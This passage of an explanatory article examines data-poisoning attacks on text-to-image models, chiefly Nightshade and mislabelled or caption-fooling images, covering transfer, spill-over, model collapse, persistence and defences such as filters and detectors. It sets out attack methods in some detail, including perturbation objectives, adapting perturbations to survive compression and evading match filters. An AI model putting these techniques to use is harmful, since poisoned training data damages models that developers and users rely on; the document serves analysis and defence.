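An attacker may not know which model will train on the images. In another test, Shan and colleagues computed the perturbations with one model and trained a different one on the altered images. Success ranged from 72 to 96% across all combinations, including those in which the two models were the same. The upper end therefore isn't evidence that the attack transfers between models, but 72% is still high for images altered using a different model.

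This result is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' claim that clean-label images computed for one model probably have little effect on others. They use the claim to motivate their own attack but don't test it, so the earlier measurements are stronger evidence. The disagreement is odd because many of the same people worked on both papers.

### Is this more than the poisoned images' share?

An ideal learner would produce wrong images in proportion to the poisoned share of a concept's training images. In the model trained from scratch, adding 500 mismatched pairs to an average of 2,260 clean images made the poisoned share 18%, yet 77% of the outputs were wrong. With 1,000 pairs, the share was 31% and 92% of the outputs were wrong. If outputs were proportional to the weighted share of each kind of image, each poisoned image would have to count as much as 15 clean ones in the first case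 and 26 in the second.

However, 2,260 may be the wrong number to compare with. It includes pictures captioned with related words, which an ideal learner would ignore when asked for a dog, because it learns each caption separately. It is also an average over concepts, some of which are much more common than others. Suppose one concept has 20 clean images and another has 4,500. The average is 2,260, but if each concept gets 500 poisoned images, they make up 96% of the first concept's pictures and 10% of the second's. The average poisoned share is then 53%, not the 18% calculated from the average of 2,260 clean images.

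The ten Midjourney words give a rough idea of how much this matters. If the 121 concepts varied in frequency as those ten words do, with the same average of 2,260 related images, the predictions would be as follows.

| | 500 mismatched pairs | 1,000 mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, if every concept has 2,260 clean images | 18% | 31% |
| Predicted, if some concepts are rarer than others | 42% | 52% |
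| The same, counting only images with the word itself | 76% | 86% |
| Measured, judged by CLIP | 77% | 92% |
| Measured, judged by people | 82% | 98% |

The third prediction is very close to the measurements. Accounting for outputs that would fail even without poisoning would narrow the gap slightly. In a similar test, Wu and colleagues found that a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 model failed about 9% of the time.

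This is only an illustration. Ten words from LAION may not resemble 121 concepts in another dataset, and a real network learns about dogs from pictures of puppies, so the third row probably goes too far. But the gap between 18% and 77% could come largely from the counting method. The dirty-label results are therefore weak evidence that a poisoned image has more influence than a clean one.

Nightshade's own results are harder to explain by counting poisoned images. By the method of the third row, 50 poisoned images would make up about 33% of a concept's pictures on average, and 200 would make up about 60%. Nightshade reports success rates of 70 to 80% with 50 images and over 84% with 200. For the finished models, a batch of 100,000 new pairs would contain only about 100 dog pictures, so 50 poisoned ones would be a third of the dog pictures in the batch, but a tiny fraction of everything those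 models had been trained on.

An ideal learner working on pixels would keep drawing dogs, so all of Nightshade's effect on what the pictures show, not just the excess over the proportional prediction, must come from the encoder or some other imperfection of the model.

### Why a minority might win

Nightshade's poisoned examples are consistent with one another, which can explain why it needs fewer images than the dirty-label attack. This consistency explains little of the dirty-label result itself, because the mismatched cat images were ordinary pictures and presumably varied as much as the dog images they competed with.

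Wu and colleagues suggest that altered images could also have more influence because they have a higher training loss, which tends to produce larger changes to the weights. They found this higher loss when they compared their altered pictures with unaltered ones that had the same kind of wrong captions. After fine-tuning on photographs captioned by the program CogVLM, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the wrong thing 95% of the time with the altered pictures and 85% with the unaltered ones.

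The advantage held in all six combinations of dataset and captioning program tested with this model, though in one it was only one percentage point. It disappeared with larger models. SDXL reached 94% with altered pictures and 93% with unaltered ones, and FLUX, a newer model from Black Forest Labs, reached 99% and 100%. With 10 generated images for each of 25 concepts, a one-point difference is too small to be meaningful. Rates so close to 100% also leave little room for an advantage.

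A high loss also explains the speed of the change better than its final size. A finished model already predicts clean dog pictures about as well as it can, so on average they hardly move its weights, while a picture it predicts badly moves them a lot. Once the model starts to drift, though, the clean pictures begin to move the weights back. In a simple model, the two effects balance when the outputs match the mixture in the training set, as in the proportional prediction.

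Guidance looks like an obvious suspect, because it amplifies the push towards cats. But it also amplifies the push towards dogs. At guidance scale $s$, the guided score at a given noise level belongs to a density proportional to $p(x)^{1-s}\,p(x\mid y)^{s}$, where $p(x)$ describes all pictures and $p(x\mid y)$ those with caption $y$. Let $e$ be the share of cats among pictures captioned "dog", and let $\pi_{\text{cat}}$ and $\pi_{\text{dog}}$ be the shares of cat and dog pictures in the whole training set. If cats and dogs don't overlap, the odds of drawing a cat instead of a dog are

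$$\left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dog}}}{\pi_{\text{cat}}}\right)^{s-1}$$

At $s=1$, these are just the odds in the training data. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, a share of 18% falls to about 5% at $s=2$, because guidance favours the majority. Cats gain only if dog pictures outnumber cat pictures in the whole dataset by more than $(1-e)/e$, which is about 4.5 here. If dogs were 20 times as common as cats, a share of 18% would rise to about half. (This treats the finished pictures as samples from a single density, which is only roughly true of guided sampling.)

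So guidance should usually weaken a dirty-label attack whose images are in the minority, unless the attacker picks a rare target. Guidance may help Nightshade more, because it favours pictures that are common under the caption and rare elsewhere, and an altered dog may have a latent code unlike that of any ordinary picture. This is speculative, but easy to check by generating images from the same poisoned model at a guidance scale of 1.

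The definition of success may also explain some of the excess. A real network, unlike an ideal learner, could blend dogs and cats into hybrids that neither CLIP nor a person would call dogs. Every such hybrid counts as a success for the attack, although the proportional prediction is only about cats.

These explanations could all be true, and the experiments don't distinguish between them. In a later paper from the same laboratory, *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the field lacks an intuitive framework for understanding such attacks.

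### The puzzle of DeepFloyd

Nightshade shifts a picture's features, so its effect should depend on which feature extractor computes them. Shan and colleagues use the image feature extractor of the attacker's own text-to-image model. For Stable Diffusion, the natural choice is the encoder that produces the latent code. DeepFloyd has no such encoder because it works directly on pixels, and Shan and colleagues don't specify which extractor they used for it.

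The omission matters because the theory predicts that DeepFloyd would be hard to attack this way. *Pixel is a Barrier* found this to be true of finished pixel-based models. DeepFloyd's base model generates an image of only 64 × 64 pixels, which further models then enlarge. Shrinking a 512 × 512 training image to that size averages each 8 × 8 block of pixels into one, so a fine pattern should mostly disappear, leaving a small picture of a dog.

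Yet the attack reportedly worked on DeepFloyd about as well as on the others. The perturbations may have coarse structure that survives the shrinking, or they may work through a mechanism that the encoder explanation leaves out. Seeing the altered images at 64 × 64 pixels would help. Until someone works this out, the DeepFloyd result is a reason to doubt the standard explanation of how Nightshade works, though not necessarily the measurements.

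### Has anyone reproduced it?

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of Nightshade's main result, or any test of its images on a diffusion transformer. Diffusion transformers, the newer type of model behind Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, use a transformer instead of the older U-Net to remove noise.

The closest thing to a replication is a short experiment by a different group, in the appendix of *Silent Branding Attack* (2025). The researchers altered various photos of dogs so that their features resembled those of a single picture of a cat. The model trained on these photos then drew that same cat whatever else was in the prompt. Given "A photo of a dog playing in the pool", it drew the cat and no pool. When the researchers used a variety of cat pictures as targets instead, the model mostly kept drawing dogs, or the image quality dropped sharply.

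This result casts some doubt on Nightshade, although the evidence is only example images, without success rates. Nightshade uses many generated cat images as targets, so it appears closer to the version that failed. But images generated from one plain prompt probably look much more alike than a collection of cat photos, and the experiment may not have tested the level of similarity that makes the attack work.

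It also suggests another reading of the 89 to 91% success with elaborate prompts. A model that draws the same cat every time would score very well on a test that only checks for the absence of a dog. The published examples from Nightshade do show different pictures for different prompts, but the success rate could be high in either case. Counting how many outputs contain the rest of the prompt, such as the pool, would distinguish the two.

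*Customization under Fire* (2026) compares its own attack with seven other methods, including Nightshade. It studies LoRAs, small add-on files that fine-tune a finished model to a style or character, so even a strong result there would be weak evidence about large-scale training.

The closest evidence for diffusion transformers comes from Wu and colleagues' mislabelled images. Their attack succeeded 99% of the time on FLUX, which shows that a transformer can learn a false link between a word and a picture as readily as older models do. They attacked 25 concepts at once with 125 mislabelled images each, so a quarter of the 12,500 fine-tuning pairs were poisoned. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, 25 images per concept were enough for a success rate above 60%. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, including 500 mislabelled images per concept, 97% of its outputs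 were wrong.

None of this shows that Nightshade's perturbations would work on FLUX. Unlike a false caption, which is false for every model, a perturbation has to suit the model's encoder, and FLUX has a different encoder from the models in the Nightshade study.

Concept sparsity has better independent support than Nightshade itself. The main attack in *Silent Branding Attack* edits a logo into training pictures so that it looks natural, for example on a bag or a wall. The altered images were far more effective when they were concentrated on one word. When the researchers fine-tuned SDXL with logos in a quarter of all the pictures, only 10.5% of the outputs contained the logo. When they put logos only on pictures of backpacks, a poisoning rate of 5% put the logo in 48.5% of the outputs for backpack prompts, and a rate of 1% put it in 8.5%.

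Real models do not always exceed the proportional prediction. When every training picture in the same experiments contained a logo, an ideal learner would have put one in every output, but the automatic detector found it in only 45% of SDXL's outputs and 24% of FLUX's. The detector will have missed some logos. Still, a network can evidently fall short of the proportional prediction for a small detail whose position varies between pictures, even if it exceeds the prediction for a consistent change to the whole image.

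In another kind of model, poisoning a tiny fraction of a full-scale training set can change the model's output. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) trained a version of CLIP on a dataset of 400 million images, 1,000 of which (0.00025%) were poisoned. In 60% of cases, this changed the model's label for a single picture the attacker had chosen. The attacker didn't control the captions, and only had to spend $1,000 on expired web domains whose pictures were still listed in the dataset. But changing the label of one picture is much easier than changing what a model draws whenever anyone asks for a dog.

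## How far does the damage spread, and how long does it last?

A diffusion model that learns a false meaning for "dog" also gets "puppy" wrong. Shan and colleagues call this effect "bleed-through", and it means that users of a poisoned model can't avoid the damage by typing a synonym.

### Distance between words

The distance between two concepts is the Euclidean distance between the vectors that the text encoder gives them. It has no natural unit, but Shan and colleagues measured the distances between synonyms and decided to count concepts less than 4.8 apart as related.

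They then poisoned single concepts in SDXL and measured how often the model drew the wrong thing for concepts at various distances.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisoned images | 300 poisoned images | 100 images, broader captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% | 84% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% | 81% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% | 78% |
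| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% | 32% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% | 5% |

The last row shows no damage, because clean models also fail up to 8% of the time. A single attack therefore badly affects about 18 neighbouring concepts, or 1% of the 2,000 tested. Beyond a certain number, extra poisoned images mostly increase the damage to neighbouring concepts. Using 300 instead of 100 raised the failure rate by 33 percentage points at distances from 6 to 9, but by only 12 points on the target, where it had little room left to rise.

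Cross-attention offers a simple explanation. A learned matrix $W$ turns the text encoder's vector $\tau$ for a word into a value vector $W\tau$. If training on poisoned images changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, the values for "dog" and "puppy" shift by $\Delta W\tau_{\text{dog}}$ and $\Delta W\tau_{\text{puppy}}$. The difference between the two shifts is

$$\Delta W\,(\tau_{\text{dog}} - \tau_{\text{puppy}})$$

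which is usually small when the two words are close. The text encoder stays fixed during training, so the network can't move the words apart.

An attacker can increase the spill-over by choosing different captions. For the last column of the table, Shan and colleagues picked captions close in meaning to the target, whether or not they contained the target word. This raised the failure rate by about 10 points at distances from 3 to 9 and barely lowered it on the target itself.

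### Artists and their styles

Distance between words doesn't explain all of the spill-over. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art" in SDXL with 200 images, the model also failed on "a painting by Michael Whelan". Whelan is a well-known fantasy artist, but the prompt contains neither "fantasy art" nor any phrase close to it. Prompts for Van Gogh's style still worked.

In a larger test, Shan and colleagues poisoned 28 art styles and asked for paintings by 195 artists known for those styles, without naming the style. With 100 poisoned images, 77 to 81% of the outputs were wrong, depending on the model. With 300, 96 to 99% were wrong. Some of these failures may not be due to the poisoning. Picasso worked in several styles, so even a clean model could draw a convincing Picasso that the classifier doesn't label as cubism, and the paper gives no clean baseline for artist names. But this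 can't explain why the failure rate rose with the number of poisoned images.

The captions may be responsible. Nightshade pairs its altered images with real captions from the web, and a caption for fantasy art may well name the artist. If so, some of the images poisoned "Michael Whelan" directly. Repeating the test with artists' names removed from the captions would show how much this contributes.

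### Hundreds of concepts at once

Two attacks can coexist in the same model. Shan and colleagues made "dog" prompts produce cats and "fantasy art" prompts produce impressionism, and a prompt that mentioned both dogs and fantasy art produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style. With hundreds of attacks, the model starts to fail on everything.

They picked nouns at random, poisoned each with 100 images, and scored the models' output on 20,000 ordinary prompts. The alignment score comes from CLIP. The table also gives the poisoned share of the training images, based on 100,000 clean images for the SDXL update and a million for the model trained from scratch.

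| Poisoned concepts | Poisoned images | SDXL: share | SDXL: alignment | SDXL: FID | From scratch: share | From scratch: alignment | From scratch: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0% | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 | 1% | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 | 2% | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 | 5% | 0.24 | 36.1 |
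| 1,000 | 100,000 | – | – | – | 9% | 0.22 | 44.2 |

A model that outputs pure noise scores 0.20 and 49.4 by the same measures, so SDXL with 500 poisoned concepts was close to useless. An FID of 49.4 is surprisingly good for noise, which normally scores in the hundreds, but the example pictures support the same conclusion. The prompts "a person", "a painting" and "seashell", which nobody had attacked, gave noticeably worse pictures at 250 poisoned concepts and something like random noise at 500 or more.

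A third of the images in the update were poisoned, which is a large share even though each altered picture looks almost unchanged. The 50,000 altered images are less than 0.01% of the more than 600 million that SDXL had already been trained on. An appendix to the paper lists only 50,000 clean images for this update, which would make the poisoned share a third at 250 concepts and half at 500. The model trained from scratch is better evidence that a small share of poisoned images can do general damage. With about 5% of its training images poisoned, it scored slightly worse than AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017.

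Ordinary spill-over could account for part of the collapse. If a typical concept has 18 neighbours within a distance of 6 among 2,000 nouns, and 250 attacks land at random, then about 90% of nouns would have at least one poisoned neighbour. Most would have two or more, each pulling towards a different wrong picture. If one attack pulls a word towards cows and another pulls it towards umbrellas, the model might draw neither.

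### The implosion study

Shan and colleagues left the cause of the collapse to future work, and Ding and colleagues took it up under the name "model implosion". They treat cross-attention as a matching problem between two networks of points. One network contains captions and the other contains images, with similar items close together in each, and every training pair tells the model that a particular caption belongs to a particular image. Their measure of how hard the matching is, called Alignment Difficulty, is

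$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i D(x_i,y_i) + \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\left|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\right|$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the image and caption of the $i$-th of $N$ training pairs, and each $D$ is a distance computed with CLIP and scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first sum is large when captions don't fit their images, and the second when similar images have dissimilar captions or dissimilar images have similar captions. Ding and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8, so the first sum has most of the weight.

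Poisoning one concept hardly changes this measure of difficulty, and the model can learn the false link as easily as a true one. Poisoning many concepts increases it. The argument is that the training pairs eventually contradict each other in more ways than the model can represent, so it would fall back on a weighted average of all the images tied to a word, which wouldn't look like anything in particular. Ding and colleagues prove that the difficulty can increase with the number of poisoned concepts, under the simplifying assumption that clean concepts are completely separate. The collapse into an average is a conjecture, and the theory doesn't predict where it would begin.

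The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on 50,000 pairs, with only 40 poisoned images per concept. The model was then prompted for concepts that had not been poisoned, and an output counted as accurate if its CLIP score exceeded a threshold that about 90% of a clean model's images pass.

| Poisoned concepts | Share of training pairs | Mismatched pairs: AD | Mismatched pairs: accuracy | Altered images: AD | Altered images: accuracy |
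|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 90% | 0.441 | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 66% | 0.446 | 72% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 44% | 0.453 | 62% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 34% | 0.465 | 55% |

Accuracy falls as difficulty rises within each type of attack, but this pattern doesn't hold across the two types. Altered images for 500 concepts gave a slightly lower difficulty than mismatched pairs for 100, yet the model did clearly worse. This is probably because the perturbations target the diffusion model's encoder, while the difficulty measure uses CLIP, which still mostly recognizes the original object.

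The larger problem is that the number of poisoned concepts and the number of poisoned images always increase together in this test. A model could get worse simply because 40% of its training data is wrong. Separating the two effects would require comparing 20,000 poisoned images spread over 500 concepts with 20,000 concentrated on 20 concepts.

The closest thing to this comparison is an experiment by Ding and colleagues on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. When they poisoned eight classes, about a third of the training images had wrong labels, but the model still drew the other two classes correctly 87% of the time. This supports the idea that variety matters, since a large share of bad images doesn't always destroy a model. But the results were erratic. With only two classes poisoned, accuracy on the other eight was 62%, compared with 96% for a clean model.

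In an ImageNet test, accuracy on unpoisoned classes fell from 74% to 19% when 100 classes were poisoned, but at that point all 5,000 images in the fine-tuning set were mislabelled.

Other models also got worse, though in different ways. Stable Diffusion 2.1 kept most of its accuracy with 100 poisoned concepts, but the share of its images that passed a visual quality test fell from 95% to 29%, and many images were a single block of colour. Ding and colleagues suspect that its decoder, which others had fine-tuned on high-quality images, can't handle the meaningless codes that an imploding model produces.

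### Inside the cross-attention layers

Cross-attention maps, which show the part of a picture linked to each word, differ between one attack and many. A single attack changes the map for the poisoned word, as when "hat" became linked to a banana, but need not affect the maps for other words. After Ding and colleagues poisoned "fish", for example, the map for "bird" still showed a bird. In a separate test with single poisoned concepts, they found that only 12% of the outputs for the poisoned concept were accurate, compared with 83% for the others, and the wrong pictures were still of good quality.

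As the number of poisoned concepts rose from 100 to 500, the maps for "seashell" and "balloon" broke up into scattered specks, although neither word counted as related to any poisoned concept under the 4.8 limit. For the prompt "a photo of dog wearing hat", the maps for "dog" and "hat" became nearly identical. The model no longer distinguished the words in the prompt, so it had little to guide the image it generated.

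The altered images together also weakened the model's link between text and pictures, even though there were apparently too few per concept to redirect most of the targets. With 40 altered images for each of 100 concepts, 81% of the model's outputs were accurate for the poisoned concepts and 72% for the unpoisoned ones. This fits the averaging account better than simple overlapping spill-over, though attacks too weak to redirect a concept on their own might still add up.

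A model can contain many false links without collapsing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Awakening the Hydra* that 500 can coexist in a working model if the attacker controls the training and ties each one to a rare trigger word. An attacker who only uploads images to the web does not control the training.

### Does clean training repair the model?

Shan and colleagues tested whether continued training on clean data undoes the effects of an attack that has stopped. They poisoned a copy of Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images for a concept, then trained it further on 200,000 random clean images. The model still drew the wrong thing 84% of the time. The failure rate before the clean training was presumably somewhat higher than 87%, which is the rate that 200 poisoned images produced on the same type of model in another test.

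This persistence is less surprising given how few of the images would show the damaged concept. If dogs are as rare as in LAION-Aesthetic, 200,000 random images would contain only about 200 dog pictures, fewer than the 500 poisoned ones. Concept sparsity therefore helps the attack and also slows the repair. A developer who knew which concept was damaged could probably repair it much faster by training on a few thousand clean pictures of it.

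The closest comparison is the repair of an imploded model, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on altered images for 500 concepts. Ding and colleagues trained it further on clean data.

| Further clean images | Accuracy over all concepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 70% |
| 20,000 | 72% |
| 30,000 | 73% |
| Clean model, for comparison | 90% |

The first 5,000 images recovered over a quarter of the lost accuracy, and 30,000 recovered half. Most of the gain came early, and the last 20,000 images added only three points. The two experiments used different models and measures, so their rates of recovery aren't directly comparable. Still, a faster start makes sense here, because any clean picture can help restore the general link between words and images, while correcting a false link for "dog" mainly requires pictures of dogs.

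Ding and colleagues conclude that going back to a saved version from before the attack is probably more efficient than trying to repair the model. The developer can only go back if they kept such a version and know roughly when the poisoned images arrived.

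## Do the effects survive ordinary processing and filtering?

Before training, developers usually resize and compress pictures from the web, discard those that don't match their captions, and often write new captions. To guard against poisoning, they can also run a detector or have another model redraw every picture. In tests by Nightshade's creators, about half of its images passed a filter that checks whether pictures match their captions, and new captions barely weakened the attack. A detector that other researchers later trained on Nightshade images caught almost all of them.

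### Resizing and recompression

Halving a picture's width and height replaces each block of 2 × 2 pixels with its average. This removes a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next but hardly changes one made of patches 16 pixels wide.

JPEG compression also removes fine patterns first. It describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of 64 waves and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed interval. At a quality setting of 75, the intervals for brightness range from about 5 for broad waves to about 60 for the finest ones. A perturbation that moves every pixel's brightness up or down by 8 steps in a random-looking pattern changes the strength of each wave by about 8. A fine wave that was absent from the original needs a strength of about 30 to survive the rounding, so compression nearly always erases it. Most of the change to the broad waves survives. If the attacker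 instead adds a single wave to each block, still changing no pixel by more than 8 steps, that wave's strength can reach about 32, just enough to survive rounding at the largest interval.

Compression should therefore destroy many perturbations, but not those that an attacker has adapted to it. Wu and colleagues' attack on captioning programs fits this prediction. Before captioning, they compressed each altered picture, blurred it or added noise. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the unprocessed pictures with the resulting captions. For the adapted attack, they included an approximation of JPEG compression when optimising the perturbations.

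| Processing before captioning | False captions, basic attack | False captions, adapted attack | Wrong outputs, basic attack | Wrong outputs, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Gaussian blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Gaussian noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

Compression and blur stopped the basic attack completely, leaving the model to draw the wrong thing about as often as a clean model does, which is about 9% of the time. The adapted perturbations also survived blur and noise better, although Wu and colleagues had prepared them only for compression. The test covered just four pairs of concepts, the ones on which the basic attack worked best.

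The processing in this test protected only the captioning program. The diffusion model still trained on the unprocessed pictures, so the results don't show whether compression would stop Nightshade, which targets the diffusion model.

Broad patterns can be fragile too. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, tested VINE, an invisible watermark that uses broad waves to survive editing. Watermarks make it easy to check whether a faint pattern is still present, although they don't mislead a model in training. After a modern image model redrew the pictures, the detector still found the watermark in 87.8% of them. Trimming less than 1% of each picture reduced this to 6.6%, because most of the signal lay along the edges.

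### Filtering by match

A match filter scores how well each picture fits its caption and discards the pairs with the lowest scores. When Shan and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter discarded 10% of clean pairs, it caught 89% of the dirty-label pairs and 47% of the Nightshade pairs.

The filter discards 47% of Nightshade's images, a higher rate than for clean images, even though Nightshade's captions are true. This suggests that the perturbation also makes a dog somewhat less recognizable as a dog to the filter's model.

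Losing 47% of the altered images does limited damage to the attack. If an attacker uploads 200, about 106 remain, and in Shan and colleagues' tests on SDXL, 100 images for a concept made 85% of the outputs for that concept wrong. The filter also removes some of the clean images that compete with the poisoned ones. But a dirty-label attacker who uploads 1,000 pairs is left with about 110, well below the 500 or more that Shan and colleagues used.

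Wu and colleagues tested four filters on their attack, each set to discard 5% of clean pairs. A filter for image quality removed 6% of the poisoned pairs and one for caption quality removed 1%, so neither was much better than discarding pairs at random. A filter for high training loss removed 45%. That would leave about 69 of the 125 poisoned pairs per concept, and in a separate test, 75 poisoned pairs still made 87% of the outputs wrong.

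The match filter removed every poisoned pair, because a picture of a statue with a caption about a cat is an obvious mismatch. When Wu and colleagues also optimised the altered pictures for a high CLIP score with their false captions, the filter removed only 6% of the pairs. They assumed that the attacker knows which model the filter uses.

### New captions

Shan and colleagues also replaced the captions of Nightshade's images with machine-written ones, which reduced the attack's success rate by less than 6 percentage points. A captioning program still describes an altered picture of a dog as a dog, so the new caption is as accurate as the old one, and changing the caption doesn't remove the perturbation. This is consistent with the match filter's results, because a picture can score as a weaker match for "dog" in one model and still get a caption about a dog from another.

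The opposite happens when the perturbation targets the captioning program. Recaptioning then puts false labels on pictures that may have had true ones. In Wu and colleagues' example, the attacker starts with a photo of a statue, $x_r$, and a photo of a cat, $x_t$, and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\phi(x_r+\delta),\,\phi(x_t)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad|\delta| < \tfrac{16}{255}$$

where $\phi$ is the image feature extractor inside the captioning program. The calculation resembles Nightshade's, but it shifts features in a different network.

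An attempt counted as successful only if the caption mentioned the cat, didn't mention the statue, and matched the cat photo better than the statue photo according to CLIP. The success rate was about 90% for high-resolution photographs but 71 to 73% for pictures from LAION-Aesthetic. Wu and colleagues suggest that the LAION pictures, which often show a single object on an empty background, leave less room to hide a perturbation. Rewording the caption request made little difference. The false captions were about as long as true ones, around 120 characters.

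When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on altered images, they used only those that had already received a false caption. They used 125 of these per concept, and an attacker with a success rate of 72% would have to upload about 174 images per concept to get that many.

The attack also depends on which program captions the training images. Perturbations designed for one program fooled others less than 1% of the time. But among the models in Wu and colleagues' survey with documented machine captions, all except those from OpenAI and Google used a publicly available program. An attacker can download such a program and design the perturbation for it.

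For programs that an attacker can't download, Wu and colleagues optimised each perturbation against eight image encoders at once. The table shows the results on programs they had not used in the optimisation.

| Captioning program | False captions |
|---|---|
| BLIP-3 | 81% |
| LLaVA | 73% |
| Google's commercial service | 45% |
| Microsoft's commercial service | 42% |
| CogVLM | 19% |

Anyone can pay to use Google's and Microsoft's captioning services, so an attacker can test images on them and upload only those that work. Models fine-tuned on such images drew the wrong thing 73% of the time with Google's captions and 82% with Microsoft's. A match filter removed only 13% of these images. Wu and colleagues reported the problem to both companies, and Microsoft replied that the problem had no security impact.

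A developer could also have several programs caption each picture and choose among the results, as Nvidia did for its model SANA. Wu and colleagues tested this with three programs. When the choice was largely random, 38% of the altered pictures received a false caption, and 60% of the model's outputs were still wrong. When the developer always chose the caption with the best CLIP score, those figures rose to 99% and 84%, because the attackers had optimised that score.

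*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) reports an attack in which one pattern can be applied to any picture. It changes only 7 of the 577 patches into which a captioning program divides an image, and it produced the intended caption in 94 to 96% of cases. But limiting the number of patches doesn't limit how visible each one is. A pattern that is the same in every picture should also be easier to find than one that varies.

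### Detecting altered images

Recaptioning and match filtering check an image's caption, which is true for a Nightshade image. A detector instead looks for the perturbation itself. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a detector that recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. At that rate, an attacker who uploaded 200 Nightshade images would have about a 4% chance of getting at least one through.

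Anyone can download the protection tools, so LightShed can run them on clean pictures to make any number of pairs of original and altered pictures. A neural network learns from these pairs to extract the perturbation from an altered picture, and LightShed then subtracts it.

LightShed probably wouldn't recognise an unknown perturbation as well. Foerster and colleagues report that a single model can recognise the work of several tools, but the LightShed project page says detection covers "known poisoning techniques", which the program learns from public examples. If an attacker keeps a new method private, there are no examples to train on. The program might still recognise the perturbation if it resembles a known one, but the 99.98% figure comes from a tool it had trained on. Detection is therefore more reliable against popular tools for artists than against an attacker who works in secret.

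A detector that raises no false alarms in tests may still flag clean pictures in practice. Martin and colleagues found that LightShed often flags ordinary Gaussian noise, so it may well discard harmless grainy photos. And if a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean pictures, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 1.8 million pictures in a dataset of 600 million. Losing them probably wouldn't matter to a developer unless they were all of the same kind.

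Even when LightShed recognises a perturbation, it may not remove it cleanly. Pleimling and colleagues, who include one of LightShed's creators, tested it on cat pictures protected by a tool called Mist, using a version that LightShed's creators had trained for Mist. A text-to-image model learned a new word from each set of pictures, and people then compared the images it generated. More than 85% of the time, they preferred images based on unprotected pictures to images based on pictures LightShed had cleaned.

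Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed failed to remove the protection. But their participants showed no significant preference between images based on unprotected pictures and images based on protected, uncleaned ones. The protection may have had little visible effect in this test, and LightShed's processing may have damaged the pictures. The study had only 15 participants, so it can't settle the question.

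LightShed's creators say they want to help artists. In a University of Cambridge statement, they call for better protection tools, and co-author Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi describes the work as "a chance to co-evolve defenses". But a perturbation that protects an artist's work is a poison to a developer, so a program that removes it helps the developer whatever its creators intended.

### Style imitation after processing

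Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the most careful test of how much protection survives, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*. They tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against style imitation, using works by five historical and five contemporary artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures per artist and tried four ways of getting around the protection, most of which involved only simple processing of the pictures.

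Raters then compared two images for the same prompt, one from a model trained on protected art that had been processed and one from a model trained on unprotected art. They judged quality and style separately, and the researchers averaged the two results. Raters would prefer the image based on protected art 50% of the time if the protection had no remaining effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

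The most effective of the four methods had a median across artists above 40% for each of the three tools. Its average was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones, so it didn't depend on the model having already learned a famous style.

Glaze also protected art less well than expected when nobody tried to bypass it. Raters preferred 30% of the images from models trained on protected art with no processing. Hönig and colleagues calculate from Glaze's original evaluation that this figure should have been at most 10%. They attribute the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning script, which artists can't control.

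Each artist's result comes from ten prompts with five raters each, so its margin of error is at least 10 percentage points, which makes 40% hard to distinguish from 50% for a single artist. Across all ten artists, the shortfall is probably real, which would mean that a little of the protection survived. Hönig and colleagues describe the best results as indistinguishable from imitation of unprotected art. That description fits best when they pick the most successful of the four methods for each prompt, but this compares the best of four attempts with a single attempt, which would give a result above 50% even if all the images were equally good.

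The raters were not artists. Most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part in a study that exposed the limits of tools they rely on. The study also didn't test Nightshade, but Nightshade shifts an image's features in much the same way as Glaze, so processing would probably weaken it too.

### How the tools' creators responded

IMPRESS's developers had earlier claimed that their program could remove Glaze's protection. According to Hönig and colleagues, Glaze's creators had objected that the IMPRESS evaluation relied on automatic scores instead of human judgment, and that the program had little effect for artists who weren't famous historical figures. The 2024 study meets both objections, since it used human raters and included contemporary artists.

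Hönig and colleagues informed the tools' creators before publishing. Glaze's creators then released version 2.1, which Hönig and colleagues say protects against the specific methods in their study. The Glaze website, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, describes the update as including "changes to resist a new attack".

An update to a protection tool can't help pictures that people have already downloaded. An artist can replace a picture online with a newly protected version, but the older copy may still be in an archive. The artist also has to choose a perturbation when publishing the picture, while an imitator can wait for a better way to remove it. Hönig and colleagues consider this a basic disadvantage that no new version of the tool can fix.

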